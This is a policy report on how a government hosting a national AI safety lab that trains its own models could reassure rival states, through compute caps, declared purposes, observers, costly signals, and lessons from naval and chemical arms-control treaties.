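# Transparency and declared limits to reassure rivals about a national AI safety lab

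## Why a safety lab that trains its own models can alarm a rival

A national AI safety lab is a publicly funded body whose stated task is to research how to make AI safe. The United States has a small one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has a larger one, the AI Security Institute. Both mainly test models that private companies have built, but some proposals would have the lab train large models of its own. A model that helps researchers study deception or loss of control can also help a government break into foreign computer networks or design weapons, and both uses require the same chips and engineers. A rival government may therefore see the lab as a bid for military or strategic advantage.

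The state that owns the laboratory (the host) can try to reassure the state that worries about it (the rival). It can declare a limit on the laboratory's computation, publish the purpose of each model, admit foreign observers, or run the laboratory jointly with other countries. States have tried similar steps in arms control for decades, often with discouraging results.

### What the proposals would train

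The clearest case for a state that trains frontier models, those about as capable as the best at the time, is Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). The project would have five functions. It would bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence. It would build highly secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks. It would compel the companies to cooperate on safety research and to train risky models in those data centres. It would give outside scientists access to large models for study, and it would give the government a cloud platform for training models for its own needs. Hammond also sorted AI work into green, orange and red tiers. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model, and the red tier holds runs so large that only the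 secure government sites may host them.

Hammond wanted the state to train models, not just test them, partly for economic reasons. Companies build what sells, so many models that would teach researchers something never get built, whereas a government can pay for training runs with no commercial value. He wanted the United States to build models far beyond what private firms could afford, including some that there is reason to think are dangerous, because he saw no other way to learn what such models can do years before they become cheap. He also wanted researchers to train models to behave badly on purpose, which he considered too risky for a private company. He estimated the cost at several billion dollars. The upper estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was $200 million.

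A rival could also see nearly every element of this plan as a threat. Knowing about a capability years before others can afford it also means having a lead of several years. Some of the data centres would be top secret, and the platform for the government's own models would belong to the same programme as the safety research. Hammond named the plan after the Manhattan Project because that project set out to master atomic weapons, not to slow them down, and a foreign military could cite his explanation as a reason for alarm.

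Two proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, stay far below this scale. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a lab that would mostly run experiments on models others have already trained, and might build smaller ones from scratch. Its budget would be too small for much more. The Federation compares the full version to an institute with about 700 staff and $130 million a year, and notes that one industry-scale model can cost hundreds of millions to create.

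The other plan, which would enlarge CAISI into a "CAISI+", calls for even less computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 top-end chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. CAISI+ could not train a frontier model with so few; Meta used a cluster of 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. However, the director of CAISI+ would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, with the power to convene emergency sessions, and some of its staff would assess how models could be turned into weapons. A rival could object to these national security connections even if it didn't believe CAISI+ had anything powerful. Under Hammond's plan, it could object to both the connections and the computing power.

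### The security dilemma

A safety lab that trains its own models can alarm a rival through what political scientists call the security dilemma. A state takes a step to protect itself, a neighbour that is unsure of its motives feels threatened and arms, and both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wants a fight. As Coe and Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), earlier scholars argued that one side's fear that the other is hostile could be enough to start the arming.

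In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the worry that the first country to own AI systems that outperform people at most or all mental work could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way in every field. They think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was, and feared for its survival, might consider a preventive attack. The writers they cite disagree widely about how likely that is. Patell and Guest also mention a more ordinary response, in which the rival develops its own AI more recklessly to keep up. A lab that exists to reduce the dangers of AI would then have led someone else to cut corners.

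Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, even though a private company, DeepMind, had built it. Rivals are even more likely to interpret a state-owned laboratory's work this way.

Talk of safety may not reassure a rival either. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that it can make matters worse, because the more convincing the claim that frontier models could cause catastrophic cyber, biological or military harm, the stronger the case for American controls on China, and the more reason China has to conclude that American labs are part of a national-security project. The essay also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had withheld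 Mythos from the general public because it could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so Beijing could see that a model restricted for safety reasons was reportedly being used by an intelligence agency.

### Four suspicions

The rival's unease is easier to address as a set of separate suspicions, because a measure that allays one may not allay the others.

- The laboratory performs larger training runs than it declares. The host announces a modest model for testing and trains a much stronger one. The same chips can do either.
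- Its models go to military or intelligence users. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever copies the weights has the model. The laboratory could report its training with perfect honesty and still hand over the result.
- It keeps hardware ready for breakout, that is, for abandoning a declared limit quickly with equipment already in hand. Here the host is keeping its promise, and the rival's complaint is about how little time would pass between a change of mind and a powerful model.
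- The open laboratory distracts from a hidden one. Everything at the declared site may be in order while the real work goes on elsewhere.

A rival's fear of undeclared AI systems is particularly hard to allay, because openness at the declared site does not show what exists elsewhere. Patell and Guest note that the rival would have to believe there are no highly capable systems it does not know about, and that proving this might require tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country.

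### Why outsiders cannot tell the difference

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to control some of them by agreement. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain which ones by grading twenty-four technologies of war on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses share a development path, how the technology is deployed, and how quickly one use can be converted to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector will see that is unrelated to the inspection.

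Applying Vaynman and Volpe's scheme to a laboratory extends it, because they graded only weapons and the platforms that carry them. Still, a training cluster scores poorly on all four of their criteria for distinguishability. Racks of accelerators, the chips specialised for AI computation, look alike whatever they compute. A model for safety research and a model for military planning can share most of their training and diverge only late, if at all. Both need a guarded hall with a large power supply. Converting a cluster from research to military use may take no longer than copying a file.

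Technologies fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone when they are widespread and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Negotiators have almost always failed to limit such technologies. Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons later that decade, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans answered that the Shuttle would never serve as a weapon, but they struggled to devise any way for the Soviets to check. A safety lab could face the same problem, because a rival might be unable to verify even an honest description of it as a civilian programme.

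A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are extremely hard to tell apart. States nevertheless let international inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear sites from other activities, which means a visitor learns little about tanks or aircraft. Civilian and military uses can also become easier to distinguish over time, as happened with rockets. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 because Soviet space launches and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles had moved into underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and stayed on open pads, so the Americans no longer needed inspections to tell them apart.

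So part of the difficulty depends on how a state chooses to build its laboratory. A host can give the laboratory its own site, with no military tenant and no shared network, which makes it somewhat less like the Shuttle and more like the reactor, but the host has no such control over what the chips can do.

### What openness gives away

A rival with enough access could settle many of its doubts. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom grant such access because it also exposes them. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. A deal between them must give the monitor a good enough chance of detecting cheating without revealing so much else that the monitor gains a dangerous advantage in a conflict. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the states reach no deal even though both would have profited from one.

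For a deal without inspections, they derive the condition under which the arming state keeps its word:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. W is what the state can expect from a conflict once it has armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses. On the left, S is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. The bracket is the probability that cheating comes to light, either because the effort succeeds and everyone sees the result or because the other side detects it first, with probability τ. δ discounts the future. If λ is 10% and foreign intelligence detects a failed effort 20% of the time, cheating surfaces with a probability of 28% per period. If detection rises to 80%, that probability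 rises to 82%, and a much smaller reward is enough to sustain the deal.

Inspectors make detection more likely, but in the model they can also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's. Visitors who see enough of a laboratory to estimate the size of a training run may also learn the layout of its power supply, which would interest a saboteur, and some of the methods that make training efficient. Patell and Guest mention the fear that verification would spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems. This problem is worse for a safety lab on Hammond's plan than for a company, because the lab would deliberately build dangerous models, the ones a rival would most want to ask about.

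Coe and Vaynman trace the trade-off through three cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts helped bring on the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of those years covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Iraq is the most relevant case for a lab's host government, because it shows that a government with nothing to hide can still look guilty if it has a real reason for secrecy.

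### Confidence-building measures

A state can reassure its rivals through smaller steps than a fully inspected treaty. These confidence-building measures make its activities easier to see or predict, usually without reducing its forces. The direct line between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963, is an early example. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information on major military activities, give notice of them and invite observers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides such measures into transparency, cooperation and constraint.

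Confidence-building measures are easy to confuse with limits and verification. A limit sets how much a state may have or do, and verification is another party's check that a declaration is true. If a laboratory publishes its computing use every month, that is a confidence-building measure. If the host promises that the figure will never pass a certain number, it has accepted a limit. Puscas would count a voluntary limit as a constraint measure, a kind that states have adopted less often than the others in multilateral talks. If the rival's engineers come and read the meters, that is verification. Declarations without checks can be incomplete or wrong. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to submit forms about their laboratories and defence research, but Puscas reports that submissions have been scant and inconsistent. Some forms contain errors caused by haste or poor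 coordination between agencies, which can also damage trust.

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab extended the idea of confidence-building measures to large AI models at a workshop held before UNIDIR's study. In the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues list crisis hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, marks of origin on AI-made content, joint exercises and shared tests. They expected governments to be reluctant about transparency, and even more reluctant to limit themselves without guarantees from adversaries. But they thought a laboratory could share its safety research and keep its performance research private, because the two are separate. This works well for tests and tools but less well for a safety lab that trains frontier models, because the model it trains as a safety experiment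 is also a powerful model.

UNIDIR then asked delegates from a group of states to score possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. A unilateral commitment to more civilian research on AI safety scored 3.3 for acceptability but 2.8 for impact, the second-lowest impact score on the list. The sample was small and Puscas treats the results as illustrative. Even so, they give a host little reason to hope that a lab's focus on safety will be enough to reassure rivals.

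Four measures apply more directly to the laboratory. The host can declare a compute cap, which is an upper limit on computation or on the chips that perform it. It can publish the purpose of each training run in advance. It can let foreign observers visit the site or work there. Finally, it can run the laboratory with the rival or under an international body (joint hosting), or with friendly states or on their soil (allied hosting). No state appears to have adopted any of these measures for a national safety lab that trains its own models. In 2024 Puscas wrote that multilateral discussion of measures for AI was at an early stage, and none of the measures she listed involved a government capping or opening such a laboratory. Hammond thought the United States should build its framework at home before anyone made it international.

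### Cheap talk and costly signals

A host can announce that its laboratory is harmless. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the statement requires no sacrifice and a government with hostile plans would make it too. Patell and Guest grant that it has some value, since officials who say the same thing for years provide a little evidence about their aims. To persuade a sceptic, though, the host needs a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile plans would have to sacrifice a lot to imitate.

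Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie his hands, by creating a penalty he will suffer later if he breaks his word, or sink costs, by spending something now. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) points out that these differ in when the cost falls and whether it depends on later conduct. The other two combinations are instalment costs, which the state will pay in future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it pays at once but can earn back through its later conduct. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI.

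| Signal | When the cost falls | Depends on later conduct? | CSET's example from AI | Example for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test models | The head of government promises publicly that no model will go to the armed forces |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Facilities for testing | The host pays for a separate civilian site with its own power supply |
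| Instalment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for chips in data centres | The host commits itself to paying for an outside chip count every year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | More interpretable models | The host deposits money with a neutral party and recovers a share for each year within its cap |

Patell and Guest doubt that sunk and instalment costs prove much when the prize is very large. Suppose a restrained host values freedom from attack at *v*. An aggressive host values it at more than *v*, because it also gains the chance to dominate its rival later. If the restrained host would accept a cost that does not depend on what it does afterwards, so would the aggressive one, and the rival learns nothing from seeing it accepted. Tied hands and reducible costs avoid this problem because they penalise a state that breaks its promise. However, they work only if the penalty exceeds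 the gain from breaking it, and a state that expected to dominate the world might not mind losing a deposit or damaging its reputation. Governments also change, and a new one may not keep a promise that its predecessor made sincerely.

This is the hardest version of the problem, and a single laboratory is probably an easier case. Patell and Guest stress that a rival unsure whether AI can confer such an advantage needs much less reassurance, only enough to keep it from drastic action. A host can also get around the question of motive by giving up options. If it never buys the extra chips, or cannot start a large training run without a foreign partner's consent, it has less power to cheat, whatever its intentions. Patell and Guest call the extreme form of this a foreclosure guarantee and consider it very difficult for AI as a whole, but it may be partly possible for a single laboratory.

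### Four questions and an example laboratory

From these arguments come four questions to put to any measure that a host might offer.

- Can the rival see it? A promise about the purpose of a run concerns something that no camera records.
- Is it costly to fake? If an aggressive host would pay the same price as an honest one, the measure says little about intentions.
- Is it slow to reverse? A rival has to plan for the next government as well as the present one, and it needs time to react.
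- What secrets does it leak? Beyond some point the host will refuse, or will agree and then obstruct.

An invented laboratory makes it possible to answer them with numbers. It has 20,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and the size of a training run is counted in FLOP. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the laboratory gets 40% of their nominal speed:

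20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

That comes to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP per day. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the laboratory draws roughly 28 megawatts. Its cluster is somewhat larger than the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and a tenth the size of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip cluster. It also has about forty times as many chips as the largest evaluation cluster in the CAISI+ estimate, so the host cannot plausibly tell its rival that the chips are only for running tests.

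## Setting a compute cap

Suppose the host declares a compute cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the example laboratory. The rival will want to know what the number limits, which kinds of computation count towards it, and whether it will still mean the same thing in two years.

### Runs, years or chips

Most proposals limit the computation used in each training run. The example laboratory performs 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so a run using its full capacity reaches the cap after 72 days, and the 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP it can perform in a year are enough for five such runs. A per-run limit addresses what a rival probably fears most, a single very powerful model, because five models trained at the cap are not equivalent to one trained with five times the computation.

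However, most of the computing that goes into a new model happens outside its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation and models that were never released. (The shares of FLOP may be higher than these shares of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.) The example laboratory could keep to its cap with one run and use the other four-fifths of the year to work out how to train a much bigger model.

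A yearly limit on total compute would cover experiments too. If the host set it at 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory could do one run at the per-run cap and use the same amount of compute for experiments. But its accelerators would be idle about 60% of the time, and the rival would reasonably ask why the host had bought so many.

The host could instead limit the number of accelerators. With 5,000, the laboratory can still train a model at the compute cap, but much more slowly.

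| | 20,000 accelerators | 5,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a run at the cap | 72 days | 289 days |
| Time for a run at twice the cap | 145 days | 579 days |
| Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 years | 8 years |
| Most it can perform in a year | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

With 20,000 accelerators, the cap is only a promise, which someone could break by letting the run continue into day 73. With 5,000, much of the limit comes from the hardware, and a government that changed its mind would have to buy, install and connect thousands more chips before it gained much. That delay reassures a rival worried about breakout more than the promise does. But the smaller cluster is harder on an honest host, because a run that fails halfway wastes almost five months and researchers have few chips for other work during the run.

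The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that limits both training runs and chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any cluster outside monitored sites with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. Scher and colleagues chose the two limits to match, since 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. By the same two-year standard, the example laboratory could keep only about 2,000 accelerators, too few to train at its own cap in a reasonable time. If it intends to use its full allowance, it needs about 5,000, enough to complete the permitted run slowly but too few to make a much larger one practical.

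Chips differ in speed and operations differ in precision, so neither chips nor FLOP are stable units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a host that replaced its 5,000 accelerators with newer ones would gain computing power while staying within a cap on chip numbers. Scher and colleagues therefore count in H100-equivalents, at 989 × 10^12 operations per second each, almost exactly the speed of the accelerators in the example. They also specify how to count FLOP, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the host and the rival could otherwise honestly disagree by a factor of two. Under their rule, a developer converts its total to 16-bit operations or counts the operations it actually performed, whichever gives the higher figure.

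### What counts towards the cap

The cap should apply to all the computation used to produce a model's weights. This includes pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from enormous quantities of text, and every later stage. If later stages did not count, the laboratory could stop at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. By repeating this, it could have a model trained with five times the cap by the end of the year. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, counts this way, adding the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run.

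The laboratory may also start from somebody else's model. It could take a model that a company had trained with ten times the cap and improve it in a few days, using little of a cap that covers only the laboratory's own computation. If the host also counts the computation used to train the original model, the laboratory can never further train a frontier model. The host could instead set a separate, lower limit on further training. Scher and colleagues set one at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their main limit, for models that exist before the treaty begins. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A ban on using these models was therefore hopeless, but a ban on large modifications still seemed feasible. A tenth of the example cap would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a week's work for the laboratory.

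A laboratory can also benefit from other developers' computation through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The European Union's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data towards its own threshold, but not the computation used to train the teacher, which is usually far larger. A host could close part of this gap by declaring which outside models its laboratory used as teachers.

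In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time, so a definition that counted only the computation that updates the weights could miss most of the work. Reinforcement learning also gets fewer operations out of each chip. If the example laboratory ran at 10% of nominal speed instead of 40%, it would take 289 days to use up its cap with 20,000 accelerators. The cap would then permit four times as much chip time as it does for pretraining.

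Most caps leave out inference, the running of a finished model. A safety laboratory would object to including it, since testing models consists largely of running them. But inference now adds to capability, because reasoning models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If a model could do AI research, thousands of copies might find better training methods without any large training run. A limit on chips would restrict this research, unlike a limit on training.

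All this has weakened the link between training compute and what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 was the better model despite using less training compute because OpenAI got more from additional training after pretraining. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The cap still rules out the very largest models, but it is a weaker guide than it once was to what the permitted models can do.

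### A fixed number or a share of the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the example cap. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a less certain estimate of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would put the cap at 4% of that figure. The cap is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle finish the laboratory's 72-day run in about a day.

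The host could define the cap as a share of the largest known run, say a tenth. This would appeal to its researchers, who would never fall too far behind the models they are supposed to understand, but it has three drawbacks for the rival. First, the cap would be uncertain, because the two estimates of the largest run give caps of 5 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and companies often keep the true figures secret. Second, the largest run may belong to a company in the host's own country, which the government could encourage to train a larger model. Third, the cap of a supposedly limited laboratory would rise quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computation behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the lower cap will rise 25-fold in two years, to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. The example laboratory would need five years to perform a run that large, so the host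 would have to keep buying chips.

A fixed number avoids these arguments and is easy to remember. A cap equal to 10% of frontier compute today would also fall to 0.4% after two more years of fivefold annual growth, which would reassure a rival that mainly fears falling behind. It would be less reassuring to a rival that fears a particular capability, such as breaking into its power grid, because developers keep learning to get more out of each FLOP.

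### How a fixed cap loosens

If training efficiency triples every year, 5 × 10^25 FLOP will be enough after two years to train a model as capable as one that initially required 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The host could fully keep its promise while the models allowed under the cap became much stronger.

A common estimate is that the computation needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, but this is rather low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets threefold by taking the falling price of running models and removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from different tests on one scale, finds about sixfold,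 with a very wide range. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an existing capability with less computation. One reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computation to make up for inefficient methods. He expected that excluding those two models would bring the figure close to earlier ones. But catch-up speed may be the right measure for a rival, which wants to know when a capability that now takes a giant training run will fit under the cap. That happens sooner if the first run was inefficient.

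| Estimate | Gain per year | What 5 × 10^25 FLOP is worth after two years, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 5 × 10^27 |
| MIRI | 60× | 1.8 × 10^29 |

The evidence behind all these numbers is poor. Epoch AI points out that companies often don't disclose how much compute they used for training, that tests quickly stop being useful, and that the statistical models tend to assume every lab has equally good methods. The estimates also don't fully capture progress in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

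A capped laboratory may gain less from algorithmic progress than the industry does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs and finds that the biggest improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A laboratory barred from scaling up would miss these larger gains. A rival would be unwise to count on this effect, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the cap, and left out gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the progress.

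To keep the permitted capability constant, the host would have to lower the cap. At threefold annual progress it would fall to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, and at tenfold to 5 × 10^23. Nobody knows which rate is right, so a fixed schedule would probably be wrong and a regular review is better. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of a technical body change the limits immediately where delay would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless a council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A single laboratory could use a smaller version, in which the host and the rival review the cap every year and a lower interim figure applies if they can't agree.

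### Tons of battleship and a tonne of nerve agent

Navies faced a similar problem between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and it allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. The parties told one another the size of the ships they laid down, but nobody had a right to inspect them. The treaty also had to define tonnage, which it measured with the ship ready for sea, including crew and ammunition but not fuel or reserve boiler water. Much like a limit on further training, another rule let a navy add no more than 3,000 tons to an existing battleship, for protection against aircraft and submarines.

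Germany accepted naval limits in agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937, and it declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons. By the treaty's measure the ship displaced about 41,000 tons, and fully loaded it displaced close to 50,000. Foreign observers could count battleships but had no way to measure their displacement from a distance. Violations sometimes came to light by accident, as in 1936, when an explosion forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia into a British dock at Gibraltar and the British discovered that it was well over its permitted 10,000 tons. A rival looking at a data centre from outside would have a similar problem, since it can see a large building more easily than it can measure a training run.

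Designers also found legal ways to get more fighting power out of each ton. Britain put all nine big guns of its battleships Nelson and Rodney in front of the bridge, which shortened the part of the hull that needed thick armour. Shipyards saved more weight by welding plates instead of riveting them. Japan also prepared for breakout. It gave its Mogami-class cruisers 6.1-inch guns so that they counted as light cruisers, but built them to take 8-inch guns, which it installed after leaving the treaties. The example laboratory is in a somewhat similar position, because its 20,000 accelerators can reach the cap in 72 days and could then exceed it by continuing to run.

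The battleship Bismarck exceeded its treaty tonnage limit by about a sixth. If training efficiency triples yearly, a laboratory's effective compute can grow by that much in under two months without breaking any rule. Concealment damaged the naval limits, but lawful efficiency gains may be the larger problem for a compute cap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a more encouraging model. It bans chemical weapons, but armies still need masks, detectors and antidotes that have been tested against real agents. A member state may therefore hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and VX, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. It must produce them at a single small-scale facility, with exceptions for small amounts, such as 10 kilograms a year at one other site for protective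 purposes.

The Convention also limits the facility's equipment. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. The state declares the facility's location, equipment and layout before work begins. Each year it reports what the facility made and used, and what it plans for the next year. Inspectors visit and can monitor the site with instruments. They have to check quantities because the limits on vessel size would not prevent a violation on their own. Five hundred litres of liquid weigh roughly half a tonne, so a few full batches could exceed the yearly limit.

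A host could copy most of this, with one declared site, a yearly total, a ceiling on chips and notice before anything changes. The reassurance would not depend on trusting a single number. If the laboratory's owners lied about the size of a run, the limited equipment would still slow them down, and if they brought in extra chips, an inspector might find them. (Chips hidden elsewhere are a separate matter, for the chemical treaty as much as for a compute cap.)

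### Thresholds already in law

Several laws and proposals contain FLOP thresholds that a host could borrow, though most of them trigger reporting or testing requirements and do not forbid anything. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Act exempts models that exist solely for scientific research, so it might not cover a safety laboratory's models. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and it mainly requires disclosure.

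*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for bans and finds that four give specific thresholds. The thresholds for an outright ban range from 10^24 FLOP, in the MIRI draft, to 10^27, so people who agree on the need for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand about where it should begin.

| Rule or draft | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence | Time for the example laboratory to reach it |
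|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, all training | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | 21 minutes |
| MIRI draft, further training of older models | 10^23 | Ban | 3.5 hours |
| MIRI draft, all training | 10^24 | Ban | 35 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, incident reports | 14 days |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclosure | 145 days |
| Highest ban in the comparison | 10^27 | Ban | 4 years |

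The example cap would be five times the European threshold, half the Californian one and fifty times the limit in the MIRI draft. A rival cannot judge from these comparisons whether the laboratory is dangerous. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use computation as a stand-in for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after training. He expected the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, 10^26 FLOP, to rise over time so that it would still affect only a few frontier models. As Koopmanschap and Barten argue, a threshold for a ban must instead fall as efficiency improves, or it will no longer cover the capabilities it was meant to prevent. A host that copied a reporting threshold and raised it along with the law would therefore give the rival very little reassurance.

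Two of the proposals also limit computing speed, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20. At full nominal speed, the example laboratory would exceed the lower limit with 20,000 accelerators but not with 5,000.

### Whether a capped laboratory is still useful

A cap low enough to reassure the rival might leave the laboratory too weak to study dangerous models. Hammond's plan calls for building models beyond the frontier, which a laboratory limited to a tenth of frontier compute cannot do. A host that wants to follow this plan should not declare such a cap, because the host would soon have to break it.

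The chemical weapons precedent is of limited use here. One tonne of nerve agent is more than enough to test gas masks but far too little to fight a war. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Convention. No comparable gap is known for AI, where a single model may be enough to do harm and copying it takes almost no effort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a margin for this uncertainty. The example cap is fifty times that figure and has no such margin.

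A laboratory can still do a lot without large training runs. It could borrow finished models from companies, test them, and use its separate allowance for further training to study how they learn to deceive or resist correction. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed laboratory would work mostly this way. The rival would know that the laboratory held frontier weights, which is not ideal, but those weights would exist in the host's country anyway. The laboratory would therefore add less to the host's power than if it trained its own frontier model.

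Some questions still require a large run from the beginning, such as whether a dangerous tendency appears during pretraining and grows with scale. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, even above its limit for banned runs, if the joint technical body oversees them and neither the United States nor China vetoes the exception. The host of a single laboratory could likewise agree to exceed its cap only with the rival's consent. This would be a much stronger commitment than a cap the host can revise alone, but it would also let the rival delay research for reasons unrelated to safety. The host would therefore probably want a deadline for objections and a neutral expert to judge them.

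## Checking the cap

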